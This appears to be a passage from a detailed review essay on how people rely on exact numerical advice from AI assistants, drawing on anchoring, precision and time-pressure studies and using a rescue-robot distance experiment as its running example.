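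Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues conclude that depth data raised awareness without adding to workload, while the VLM without depth data did add to it. But average workload was almost the same with depth data (3.29) as without it (3.30), and both were well above the 2.56 for video alone. The increase was statistically significant without depth data (p = 0.039) but not with it (p = 0.686), and a non-significant result from seven people is weak evidence that nothing changed. The published values match a test on only five pairs of scores, which would happen if two people gave identical scores both times and the test dropped them. Either assistant may have made the task more tiring, and the study was too small to show whether depth data reduced that effect.

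The voice quality questionnaire covers how accurate and reliable a speech system seems, so it comes closer than the others to measuring trust. Oddly, participants gave an average rating of 4.21 after the video-only condition, in which no assistant spoke to them, and barely more after using an assistant. Since the ratings were so similar with and without an assistant, they are unlikely to show whether people trust a particular number.

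Among the people with depth data, those who were more confident tended to report less awareness (a correlation of −0.62) and less workload (−0.44). Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that depth data made the scene easier to process. Among the people without depth data, those who were more confident tended to report much more awareness (0.89). However, with seven people, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative correlations could easily be noise.

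### No planted errors and little time pressure

No participant received a deliberately wrong reading. Everyone with depth data had an assistant that was much better than they were, so it made sense to follow it. The results are good evidence that measured distances can help, but they don't demonstrate over-reliance, because a careful participant and a credulous one would have given almost the same answers.

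The two would have diverged if the assistant had measured the wall behind the manikin and reported, say, 5 metres. A participant who started at 2.64 metres and still gave the assistant's figure a weight of 0.87 would have answered about 4.7 metres, nearly a metre and a half too far. It is unknown whether people would have done that, and some might have looked at the video again and rejected the figure.

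Participants would have had trouble catching smaller errors. Their own guesses from the video were typically 1.10 metres off for the manikin and 2.29 metres off for the window, so a report that placed the window two metres too far away would often have been at least as close to their guesses as the correct distance. This is an inference from the spread of their unaided guesses, which the study didn't test. It suggests that the people who gain most from a measured distance are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

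The depth group went through all the steps needed to calculate the weight of advice, so publishing each person's numbers would have shown who copied the assistant, who compromised and who ignored it. Researchers repeating the experiment could also plant errors and record whether participants check the answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend.

The procedure described in the study also lacks a deadline, although the summary refers to better judgments "under time pressure". Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation couldn't fully reproduce the complexity, stress and time pressure of a real emergency. Nothing in the scene moved or blocked the view unexpectedly. The workload questionnaire has a scale for feeling rushed, but the published score averages it with five others.

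The assistant's slowness probably reduced the pressure further. Participants knew about the 30-second wait for a reply, and several complained that it broke their concentration and lowered their confidence in the assistant. But the wait also gave them time to study the video before they heard the number, so any tendency to accept the number without looking would have been weaker than in a hurried search. However, a long wait may make people reluctant to ask for a second reading, which is one of the few checks available to them.

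The session lasted 30 to 40 minutes and covered two targets, which is too short to show how trust develops. The researchers treat confidence and workload as indirect signs of trust, and they call for longer studies in which the assistant's reliability varies. They don't appear to have published such a study by October 2026, although two doctoral projects at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology continue this research.

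One project, on voice agents for emergency services, runs until September 2028. According to FFG's *Gen VOICES* (2025), a project summary from Austria's research funding agency, it aims to move the models from outside servers to fast local computers, partly to shorten delays. The prototype's VLM already ran on a local computer, so moving the models won't be enough by itself to fix the delays.

The other project began in March 2026 and concerns robots and other physically present AI systems. FFG's *Embodied AI* (2026) describes plans to combine questionnaires with physiological signals and records of behaviour, which could supply the measure of reliance that the distance experiment lacked. But its stated goal is to find a way to design and evaluate such systems that maximises trust. More trust would make the mistake worse for a user whose robot has just measured the wrong object.

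## Why exact figures persuade more than round ones

Participants with depth data in the robot experiment probably all heard distances with decimals, so the experiment can't show whether the decimals made them more willing to repeat the figure. Psychologists have studied that question mostly with prices. An exact price usually pulls people's estimates closer to it than a round price of almost the same size does, which is a form of anchoring.

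Researchers disagree about why exact figures persuade more than round ones. If an exact figure changes the mental scale on which people adjust their estimates, the effect should be the same regardless of who or what supplies the figure. If exact digits persuade because they suggest a well-informed speaker, the effect should depend on whether people see the assistant as a well-informed speaker.

### Smaller steps from an exact number

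Janiszewski and Uy (2008) proposed in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* that people move away from an anchor in steps, and that an exact anchor makes the steps smaller. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Pricing and the brain*, participants in one of their scenarios learned the retail price of a plasma television and guessed what it had cost the retailer. Those who saw $5,000 guessed much lower than those who saw $4,988 or $5,012. The size of the price can't explain the difference, since one exact price was below $5,000 and the other above it. People who saw the round price were also much more likely to answer with a round number.

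Suppose a firefighter hears that a victim is "3 metres" away, thinks this sounds too near, and adjusts upwards in half-metre steps. Two steps lead to 4 metres. A second firefighter hears "3.02 metres" and moves in steps of 10 centimetres, so two steps lead only to 3.22. In general:

adjustment = number of steps × size of each step

The model also predicts that someone with a strong reason to move will take more steps, and that each extra step will widen the gap between the two scales. After five steps, the firefighters would be at 5.5 metres and 3.52 metres, nearly 2 metres apart instead of 0.78.

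Janiszewski and Uy tested this prediction with 59 people. Some read scenarios that encouraged only a slight adjustment, for example by saying that the television's cost would be only slightly less than $5,000. Others read versions without the remark. The table gives the average adjustments on a scale centred near zero. A higher score means a larger move away from the anchor.

| Wording of the scenario | Exact anchor | Round anchor | Difference |
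|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged a slight adjustment | −0.76 | −0.23 | 0.53 |
| Left room for a larger adjustment | −0.04 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The gap nearly doubled, as the model predicts. But when a researcher named Chandler repeated the experiment with about 120 people, the gap didn't widen detectably. People still moved less from exact anchors than from round ones, and FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a database of replications, records the replication as successful. (The replication is older than the 2023 date given in the entry.) Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018), a blog post re-examining the replication, calls that verdict a coding mistake because the widening gap was the original experiment's key finding.

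Both accounts agree that the basic effect replicated and the widening gap did not. The widening gap was the evidence for steps in particular, whereas almost any explanation of anchoring could account for the basic effect. The basic effect was also much weaker in the replication, where exact and round anchors differed by about 0.46 SDs, compared with about 2.1 in the original. These estimates come from the published test statistics and assume groups of equal size.

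Janiszewski and Uy also studied 12,581 house sales in Florida. Sellers who asked for an exact price, such as $499,500 instead of $500,000, got closer to their asking price. The effect was statistically clear but small. The test quoted in Replication Index implies that the exactness of the list price explained about 0.2% of the variation in sale prices that the rest of the model left unexplained. Sellers who name an exact price may also differ from other sellers, for instance by being better informed or less willing to bargain.

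*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) challenges the broader idea that people adjust in steps at all. If each step takes time, people who have less time should take fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. None of the paper's four preregistered studies, with 898 people in total, showed this.

In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was about half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km more after high figures than after low ones, although the rivers were about equally long. A two-minute limit halved the typical time people spent on the questionnaire but did not significantly strengthen the effect.

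This evidence counts against the step model but doesn't rule it out. The people with the time limit reported feeling no more hurried than the others, and if each step takes a fraction of a second, they would have finished adjusting long before any of these deadlines. Röseler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who reported their intermediate values during a price negotiation did move in steps. None of the four studies compared exact anchors with round ones, so they don't show whether a firefighter adjusts from "3.02" in smaller steps than from "3", but they do weaken the case for assuming it.

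### Digits as a sign of confidence

People also judge a person by how precise their numbers are. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed this in 2014 with two experiments. In one, participants rated how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions. Participants rated an answer such as "2,611 miles" as more confident than "2,600 miles", as InvestmentNews reported in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

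In the other experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods using suggestions from an audience, such as $60 or $63, and then chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had given exact figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this preference.

Smaller mental steps can't easily explain the choice of adviser, because participants were deciding whom to listen to next, which doesn't involve adjusting from a number. At the least, people seem to infer something about the source from the digits, even if the digits also affect their estimates in other ways.

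*The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) compares the two explanations. If exact numbers persuade because they make people think on a finer scale, more digits should always strengthen the anchor, for experts and amateurs alike. If they persuade because they make the speaker seem competent, they should fail with listeners who know that a competent speaker wouldn't be so exact.

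In the first experiment, 223 German estate agents and 230 people from other occupations read a detailed listing for a house and stated the most they would pay for it. The asking price was always within about €1,200 of €980,000, but its precision ranged from two exact digits (€980,000) to eight (such as €978,781.63). The table gives values calculated from the published regression coefficients, which are evidently in thousands of euros.

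| Exact digits in the price | Example | Amateurs would pay up to | Estate agents would pay up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €980,000 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 5 | €978,790 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 8 | €978,781.63 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

Each extra exact digit raised the amateurs' limit by about €30,000. The agents' limit rose until the price had about five exact digits, then fell. With eight exact digits, it was lower than with a round price. Loschelder and colleagues call this the too-much-precision effect. They report the same contrast between experts and amateurs across five experiments with 1,320 people, in trades that included jewellery, cars and houses.

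The participants also rated how competent the seller seemed. Statistically, those ratings accounted for part of the effect in both groups. The exactness of the participants' own counteroffers, used as a sign that they were thinking on a finer scale, accounted for almost none of it. This favours the competence explanation, though the number of digits in a counteroffer may be a poor measure of that scale. The difference in shape between the two groups' curves fell just short of significance in this experiment (p = 0.067), and the purchase was hypothetical.

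A good reason for the digits can make a very exact figure persuasive to experts again. *$384,961.42 for a House?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another of the experiments, in which car salespeople saw a very exact price with an explanation of what had gone into it, such as recent inspections and a small scratch. They were willing to pay as much as they would have with a moderately exact price. An assistant that said "3.02 metres, measured by the depth camera" might satisfy a sceptical officer in the same way. If the camera had measured the door frame, the explanation would be true but no help.

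In a negotiation the other party wants something, so a seller who names an absurdly exact price may look like an amateur trying to impress. An adviser has less obvious reason to bluff. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020) therefore tested, in a preregistered study of 195 people, whether people rely more on advice the more exact it is or whether overly exact advice backfires.

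The data supported a weak form of the first. People followed advice more closely as it became more exact, but the rise was not strong at every increase in precision. They also followed advice more closely when they rated its quality higher, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of precision. Schultze and Loschelder did not manipulate perceived quality, so the ratings could reflect people's willingness to take the advice rather than cause it.

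The result doesn't contradict the findings with estate agents, since precise figures backfired only with people who knew the trade. No one has tested whether experienced firefighters react to "3.02 metres" as the agents did to cents in a house price. They may know that nobody can judge a distance to the centimetre by eye, but also that instruments routinely report distances to the centimetre.

### What a cooperative speaker would say

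The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation helps explain why exact figures suggest competence. He argued that people expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and to say only what they have grounds for. Listeners with these expectations will infer that a speaker who gives a distance to the centimetre knows it to the centimetre and thinks that centimetres matter.

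In a study reported in *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) told 45 people about two reports of a marathon winner's time, one of 2 hours 48 minutes and the other of 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Most of them (82%) thought the second report more likely to suggest a close finish. The time doesn't describe the runner-up, but listeners infer that a speaker would hardly mention hundredths of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead.

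Zhang and Schwarz then tested whether exact numbers still influence people more than round ones when nobody has chosen them. In an online study, 112 people estimated what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. Half the participants learned the price from a major retailer. The others picked three retailers and watched a computer program display the average price after a few seconds of apparent calculation. The table shows how far below the retail price the participants' estimates were.

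| Source of the retail price | Round price ($30) | Exact price ($29.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.2 | $4.7 |
| Computer program | $7.6 | $8.1 |

When a retailer gave the price, people adjusted down by 27% from a round figure but by only 16% from an exact one. When a program gave the price, the exact figure had no advantage. Zhang and Schwarz attribute the difference to communicative intent, which people assume a retailer has but a calculation does not.

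The experiment is weak evidence that the decimals in an AI assistant's "3.02 metres" would be harmless because listeners would ignore them. The retailer stated one price, while the program averaged three, and an average is rarely a round number. People may have ignored the 75 cents for that reason, rather than because the figure came from a machine. Each cell of the table also had only about 28 participants, and the crucial comparison just passed the usual significance threshold (p < 0.04).

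The program was also unlike a present-day assistant, because it displayed a progress message and then filled in a template. A language model answers the question in a full sentence, often aloud, which gives a listener more reason to treat it as a speaker. This is an inference from how the two systems behave, since Zhang and Schwarz had no such assistant to test.

In their other experiments, they tested the effect of relevance by telling people that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The extra decimal raised people's estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41% to 47%. It made no reliable difference to their estimates for the player ranked 108th, for whom a fifth of a percentage point is irrelevant.

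James's figure, whether round or exact, still influenced estimates for the distant player. People who had heard it guessed about 33%, compared with 42% among those who hadn't. Rounding a number can therefore remove the extra influence of exact digits without removing the anchor. A firefighter told "about 3 metres" when the victim is 6 metres away still has the wrong number in mind.

In earlier work, Zhang and Schwarz had found that finer units (120 minutes instead of 2 hours) also lose their influence when listeners think the speaker is untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent in the subject. *Context, precision and social perception* found that the impression a speaker gives by saying "forty-nine minutes" or "around fifty minutes" about the same trip depends on the context. In a rescue, an exact distance seems relevant, and the firefighter has good reason to think that the assistant's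 makers intended it to be useful. The conversational account predicts the strongest effect under those conditions, if people apply the same assumptions to machines as they do to human speakers.

### Why the cue works for people and fails for machines

Treating exactness as a sign of knowledge is usually reasonable. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) had 40 people read 40 facts, then asked them about 20. The correct answers were all four-digit numbers that didn't end in zero, but slightly more than half of the participants' answers ended in zero, because people round when they are unsure.

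For 29 of the 40 people, more exact answers tended to be more accurate. The average correlation was modest, at 0.22. Among those who varied their precision, the correlation was still 0.18 after allowing for stated confidence, so the digits contained some information that the confidence ratings did not. A listener who gives a little more weight to a person's more exact answers is using a weak but real signal.

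An exact figure signals accuracy only because people vary how precisely they answer. Seven of the 40 participants gave an exact answer to every question. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident than the others. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these people typed meaningless final digits when they were unsure. Seven people are too few to establish a type, but a similar group appeared in the pilot.

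A firefighter who has spent a lifetime hearing colleagues say "about three metres" when they are guessing will assume that "3.02" is not a guess. But if an assistant's software always prints two decimals, a bad reading will look as precise as a good one.

Welsh and colleagues describe a convention from physical measurement that shows how large the mismatch can be. A stated value is supposed to be correct to within half of its smallest unit, so "3 metres" means between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, and "3.02 metres" means between 3.015 and 3.025. If the assistant's errors follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.5 metres, as in the earlier examples, the true distance would fall within the round answer's range about 68% of the time and within the exact answer's range less than 1% of the time.

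The firefighter's inference has some merit, because in ordinary life a distance given to two decimals usually comes from a tape measure or a laser, while one without decimals is usually judged by eye. If the assistant has a depth camera, the firefighter is right to infer from "3.02 metres" that an instrument was involved. But if a VLM estimated the distance from a picture, the same wording leads the firefighter to infer a measurement that never took place.

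### Exact advice from machines

In five studies of AI-generated information for consumers, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found that people rated the information more highly and were more inclined to act on it when it came in exact form. These results point the other way from those of Zhang and Schwarz. In three of the studies, trust in the information statistically accounted for the effect. The effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the product it recommended.

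The two sets of results may not conflict. People in 2021 may have thought of an "AI" that makes recommendations as closer to an adviser than to a program that averages prices. The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people's estimates stayed from a number, while Kim and colleagues measured evaluations and intentions, and someone can like an exact recommendation without relying on it. Still, five studies with AI as the stated source are better evidence about assistants than one condition of a price experiment.

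Apart from any effect of precision, a number can have more influence when it is described as the output of an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants gave it 0.30. Researchers who were asked to predict the outcome of one of the paper's studies had expected people to prefer human advice.

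The advice also raised participants' confidence. They estimated how likely they were to be within 10 pounds of the true weight, a question similar to the one about 10 centimetres in the robot experiment. Their average answer rose from 71% to 80% after advice from the "algorithm", and from 71% to 75% after the same advice from people. The extra confidence was warranted because the advice was nearly perfect. If the advice had been 30 pounds off, the "algorithm" label could have made people more confident in a worse answer.

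A weight of 0.45 was too low for advice this good. Logg and colleagues also found that professional national security forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Expertise protected the estate agents from being swayed by meaningless digits, but a general reluctance to take numbers from a machine makes people less accurate when the machine is right.

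People's preference for algorithms is stronger when the task is harder. In the crowd-counting experiments described earlier, Bogert and colleagues also compared easy and hard pictures. In the first experiment, where all the advice was correct, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy pictures and by about a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, where the same people saw both labels, the algorithm had an advantage only on hard pictures. People with better initial guesses were no less drawn to the algorithm than those with worse ones. A smoky room is also hard to judge, but difficulty made only a small difference in these experiments.

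None of these experiments varied both a number's precision and its source. The figure of 163 pounds was equally exact under both labels, so it is unclear whether an algorithm's decimals would add to the influence of its label. They might, but people may also expect a computer to be exact. In that case, they would learn nothing new from the decimals, and a round number would stand out instead.

Recent work with language models has mostly studied questions other than numerical precision. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser and then answer again. Participants went along with language models 83% of the time and with other participants 65% of the time. A conversation with a model also persuaded people considerably more than a line of text stating the model's answer. That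 fits the idea that people respond to a conversational system as a speaker, but a model in conversation can also offer arguments. Each question had only two possible answers, so the study did not test the effect of numerical precision.

A closer test involved 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with advice from a language model. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the researchers compared a standing disclaimer, highlighting of the model's uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. They did not vary the number of digits in the advice.

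No published experiment appears to have compared how much a language model sways people when it gives the same distance as "3.02 metres" and as "about 3 metres". Such a test would be much more informative if the researchers also told half the participants that the software prints two decimals whatever it has measured. If the effect of exact figures depends on inferences about the speaker, it should shrink or disappear in that group. It should persist if it comes from a finer mental scale, in which case a warning about the decimals would do little good.

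## What time pressure does to checking

A firefighter who hears "3.02 metres" can only find out that the figure is wrong by checking it against something else, which takes time. In experiments, people under a deadline often follow AI advice more closely, particularly when they see it before forming their own view, though other experiments found no such change. Relying more on the advice isn't always a mistake, because time pressure also makes people's unaided judgments worse.

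### The steps a deadline can remove

To check a stated distance, the firefighter makes their own estimate, compares it with the assistant's figure, looks for other evidence if the two disagree, and decides what to do. Under a deadline, the firefighter may skip any of these steps except the decision.

Suppose the assistant has measured the distance to a door frame instead of the victim, as in the earlier example. A firefighter who has already judged the distance by eye will notice that the two figures differ. A colleague who hears the assistant's figure first and sets off at once has nothing to compare it with, and so no reason to investigate. Skipping the initial estimate therefore tends to remove the next two steps as well. Someone who notices the difference but has no time to investigate is better off, but still has to choose between the two numbers or combine them.

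Looking for other evidence is usually the slowest step in checking. A rough estimate by eye may take one second, whereas another reading from the robot prototype took about 30 seconds. A ten-second deadline would leave time for a glance at the scene but not for another reading.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much people look before they decide. Their 45 participants searched X-ray pictures of bags for guns and knives through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the software could record how much of each picture they uncovered. They had 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a threat.

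People with 5 seconds uncovered less of the bags that contained no threat, partly because nobody can move a mouse as far in half the time. But these bags needed the most searching, since a person can stop after finding a knife but has to look everywhere to rule one out. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) found that people in a simulated medical search searched less under time pressure and also when they had an aid, which they followed without checking thoroughly. A firefighter checking that nothing stands between the camera and the victim is also looking for something that is usually absent, so time pressure may well make that check less thorough.

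### How advice gives one answer a head start

The drift-diffusion model is a common psychological account of quick choices between two options. As a person gathers noisy evidence, a running total drifts up or down until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the choice. For the firefighter, the upper boundary could stand for "act on the number" and the lower one for "look again". The starting point represents any leaning the person has before seeing the evidence, and the gap between the boundaries represents how much evidence they require.

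Advice can move the starting point towards "act", so that the firefighter needs less evidence to agree with the number and more to reject it. A deadline usually brings the boundaries closer together, because a hurried person settles for less evidence. If the boundaries are at 0 and a, the starting point is z, the average drift is v, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then:

chance of acting on the number = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

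The table applies this to a wrong number, using values invented for illustration. The drift is set to −0.5 because the scene mostly contradicts the number.

| Time available | Neutral starting point | Starting point moved 0.4 towards acting |
|---|---|---|
| Ample (boundaries 2 apart) | 27% | 48% |
| Short (boundaries 1 apart) | 38% | 85% |

The same shift in the starting point adds 21 percentage points to the chance of acting on the wrong number when there is ample time, and 47 when time is short. Advice can therefore have more influence under a deadline even if people trust it no more than before. This holds only if the shift stays the same size. If it shrinks in proportion to the gap between the boundaries, the advice again adds only 21 points under time pressure, and the chance of acting on the wrong number is 59%.

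*Under Pressure*, a Utrecht University master's thesis by van Rossum (2025), provides a small piece of evidence. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from a human or an AI that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When van Rossum fitted the model to their choices, the advice mainly shifted the starting point, and people leaned more towards agreeing with the advice under time pressure.

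The findings apply less clearly to AI assistants. Time pressure increased agreement with the more accurate human advisers but not with the more accurate AI. People with enough time tended to go against the AI that was right 60% of the time, and time pressure weakened that tendency. Each person had only one type of adviser, so each comparison uses only part of a small sample.

### Pathology staff and an exact percentage

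The closest experiment to a hurried person getting an exact figure from an AI was in pathology. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. The AI's advice was a single percentage, such as 61%, with no range around it. It came from a real model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others.

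Participants judged 20 images on their own. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's figure beside them. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. They counted automation bias only when a participant was correct at first and then wrong in the second round, after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. They also calculated an alignment score, which equals the weight of advice when the second estimate lies between the first one and the AI's figure.

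| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Alignment with the AI in those cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Alignment with the AI, all images | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Average error without AI, all images | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI, all images | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

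Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, correct advice fixed a mistake. Under the countdown, wrong advice overturned correct judgments just as often, but the resulting errors were larger on average. A count based on a threshold would not show this difference, because a move from 20% to 30% counts the same as a move from 20% to 60%.

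The evidence for larger errors is weak, though. Each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely (SDs of 17.4 and 20.7 points). Assuming the cases are independent, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report only descriptive statistics for these cases. The evidence that alignment rose across all images is stronger (p < 0.01).

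The 7% is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including many where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. People who had a correct answer and saw a wrong figure therefore yielded to it more than 7% of the time. On the other hand, two guesses made two weeks apart will rarely match, so some would have crossed the 25% line without any advice. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how many.

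Some of the extra reliance may have been justified. The countdown raised the participants' unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, an increase of roughly 27% in variance. By the formula for weighting two estimates, if 0.49 was the right weight on the AI's figure without the countdown, then 0.55 was the right weight with the countdown, which matches the observed alignment. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes unbiased, independent errors and the alignment score is only an approximate weight. But it shows that people can rely more on advice under pressure without relying on it too much. Relying more on the AI still makes their estimates worse whenever its figure is badly wrong.

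### Puzzles and hotel reviews against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of AI advice matters. In each puzzle, online participants used a set of rules to prescribe medicine to a fictional sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short explanation. One group saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, a second saw it only after giving an answer, a third got no advice and a fourth got a random mixture. Under time pressure, an on-screen timer showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could go over it.

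In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who saw the advice first followed poor recommendations 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike. The pathology experiment also tested the same people with and without a clock, so it could have missed an effect for the same reason.

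In the second experiment, 316 people therefore each did a single 20-minute block, with or without the timer. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 for accuracy, and choosing the inferior one scored 0.5.

| When the advice came | Followed poor advice: no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer / timer | Accuracy: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | not applicable | 86 / 44 | 0.66 / 0.51 |
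| Before the person answered | 41% / 59% | 76 / 41 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| After a first answer | 36% / 44% | 79 / 55 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Random mixture | 50% / 44% | 76 / 54 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

The rise from 41% to 59% was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Some of the rise may not reflect reliance, because the measure counts every answer that matches a poor recommendation, including mistakes the person would have made alone. People without advice also made more mistakes when the timer was running.

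Despite the extra reliance, early advice protected accuracy, which the timer lowered by 15 points for people without advice but by only 3 for people with early advice. The AI was worth following because it was right more often than a hurried person, even though participants accepted more of its mistakes. That reasoning holds when all mistakes are equally harmful, as they were in the puzzles, but would fail if the AI's rare errors were much more harmful than ordinary ones, such as giving a distance for the wrong room.

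People who often followed poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, this group's accuracy on hard puzzles with the timer running was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it, though answering first took longer.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure. In the study, 302 people judged whether each of 24 hotel reviews was genuine or deceptive. They gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict, and answered again. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. A correct answer earned $0.50. For one third of the reviews, participants also lost $0.80 for a wrong answer, and for another third, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered within 30 seconds.

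Pressure significantly predicted the accuracy of the final answers, but not how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice or how often people with a correct first answer resisted wrong advice, the study's two measures of reliance. Haduong and Smith still conclude from the averages that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported going along with it on the timed reviews. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts in each condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

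Participants who had 30 seconds per review used only about 20, though they took about 30 when there was no limit. Feeling rushed was apparently enough to make them stop early. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Unaided people judge only about 55% of these reviews correctly, so extra care doesn't help much.

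### Why the results conflict

Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation (a 2008 conference paper by Rice, Hughes, McCarley and Keller) and another in which it reduced reliance. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment closely related to the first, in which people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Time pressure made them depend on the aid more, which improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed performance when it was not.

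*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) is the study cited for reduced reliance. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each luggage X-ray. The abstract describes changes in performance but no drop in reliance. Time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid when the advice came before people inspected the bag, but only without the aid when the advice came afterwards. The two cited studies therefore conflict less than the citation suggests, because someone can depend more on an aid and still perform worse.

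*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a clearer exception to the idea that hurry increases reliance. Shaw and Nave gave 485 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. About half of the participants had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people with the limit were no more likely to follow its wrong answers (72.3% of the time, against 74.6% without it). They followed its correct answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%), though some of them may have run out of time.

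In contrast, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports more reliance under time pressure. In the study, 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces only briefly, but when the system was wrong, accuracy fell at every viewing time.

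| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | With the puzzle | Followed poor advice more often (41% to 59%) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | After a first answer | Small, uncertain rise (36% to 44%) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image, two weeks after an unaided estimate | Moved closer to the AI, with no more overturned judgments |
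| Hua and colleagues | After a first answer, with the faces gone | Gained more from the advice |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | No significant change in reliance |
| Shaw and Nave | On request | Followed wrong advice about as often (75% and 72%) |

The order of advice and judgment explains part of the pattern. People who answer before seeing the advice have their own figure to defend, even under a deadline. The puzzle results fit this idea, but the rise in reliance was only 10 points larger when the advice came first, with a standard error of about 9 according to the published figures. The face-matching result doesn't fit, since participants answered first and still gained more from the advice when hurried. But the faces had disappeared by the time the advice appeared, so participants couldn't look again. They had only a weak impression to weigh against advice from a system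 they knew was accurate, so it was reasonable to rely on it more.

Difficulty may also matter. In an earlier version of the face experiment, Hua and colleagues used an easier test and found no significant effect of time pressure. They suspected that people had done too well unaided to need the system, so they switched to harder faces. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. Difficulty can't explain everything, because the hotel reviews were nearly impossible to judge and time pressure still had no significant effect on reliance. Extra time may not have helped people judge the reviews, in which case a deadline wouldn't have made their own judgment worse.

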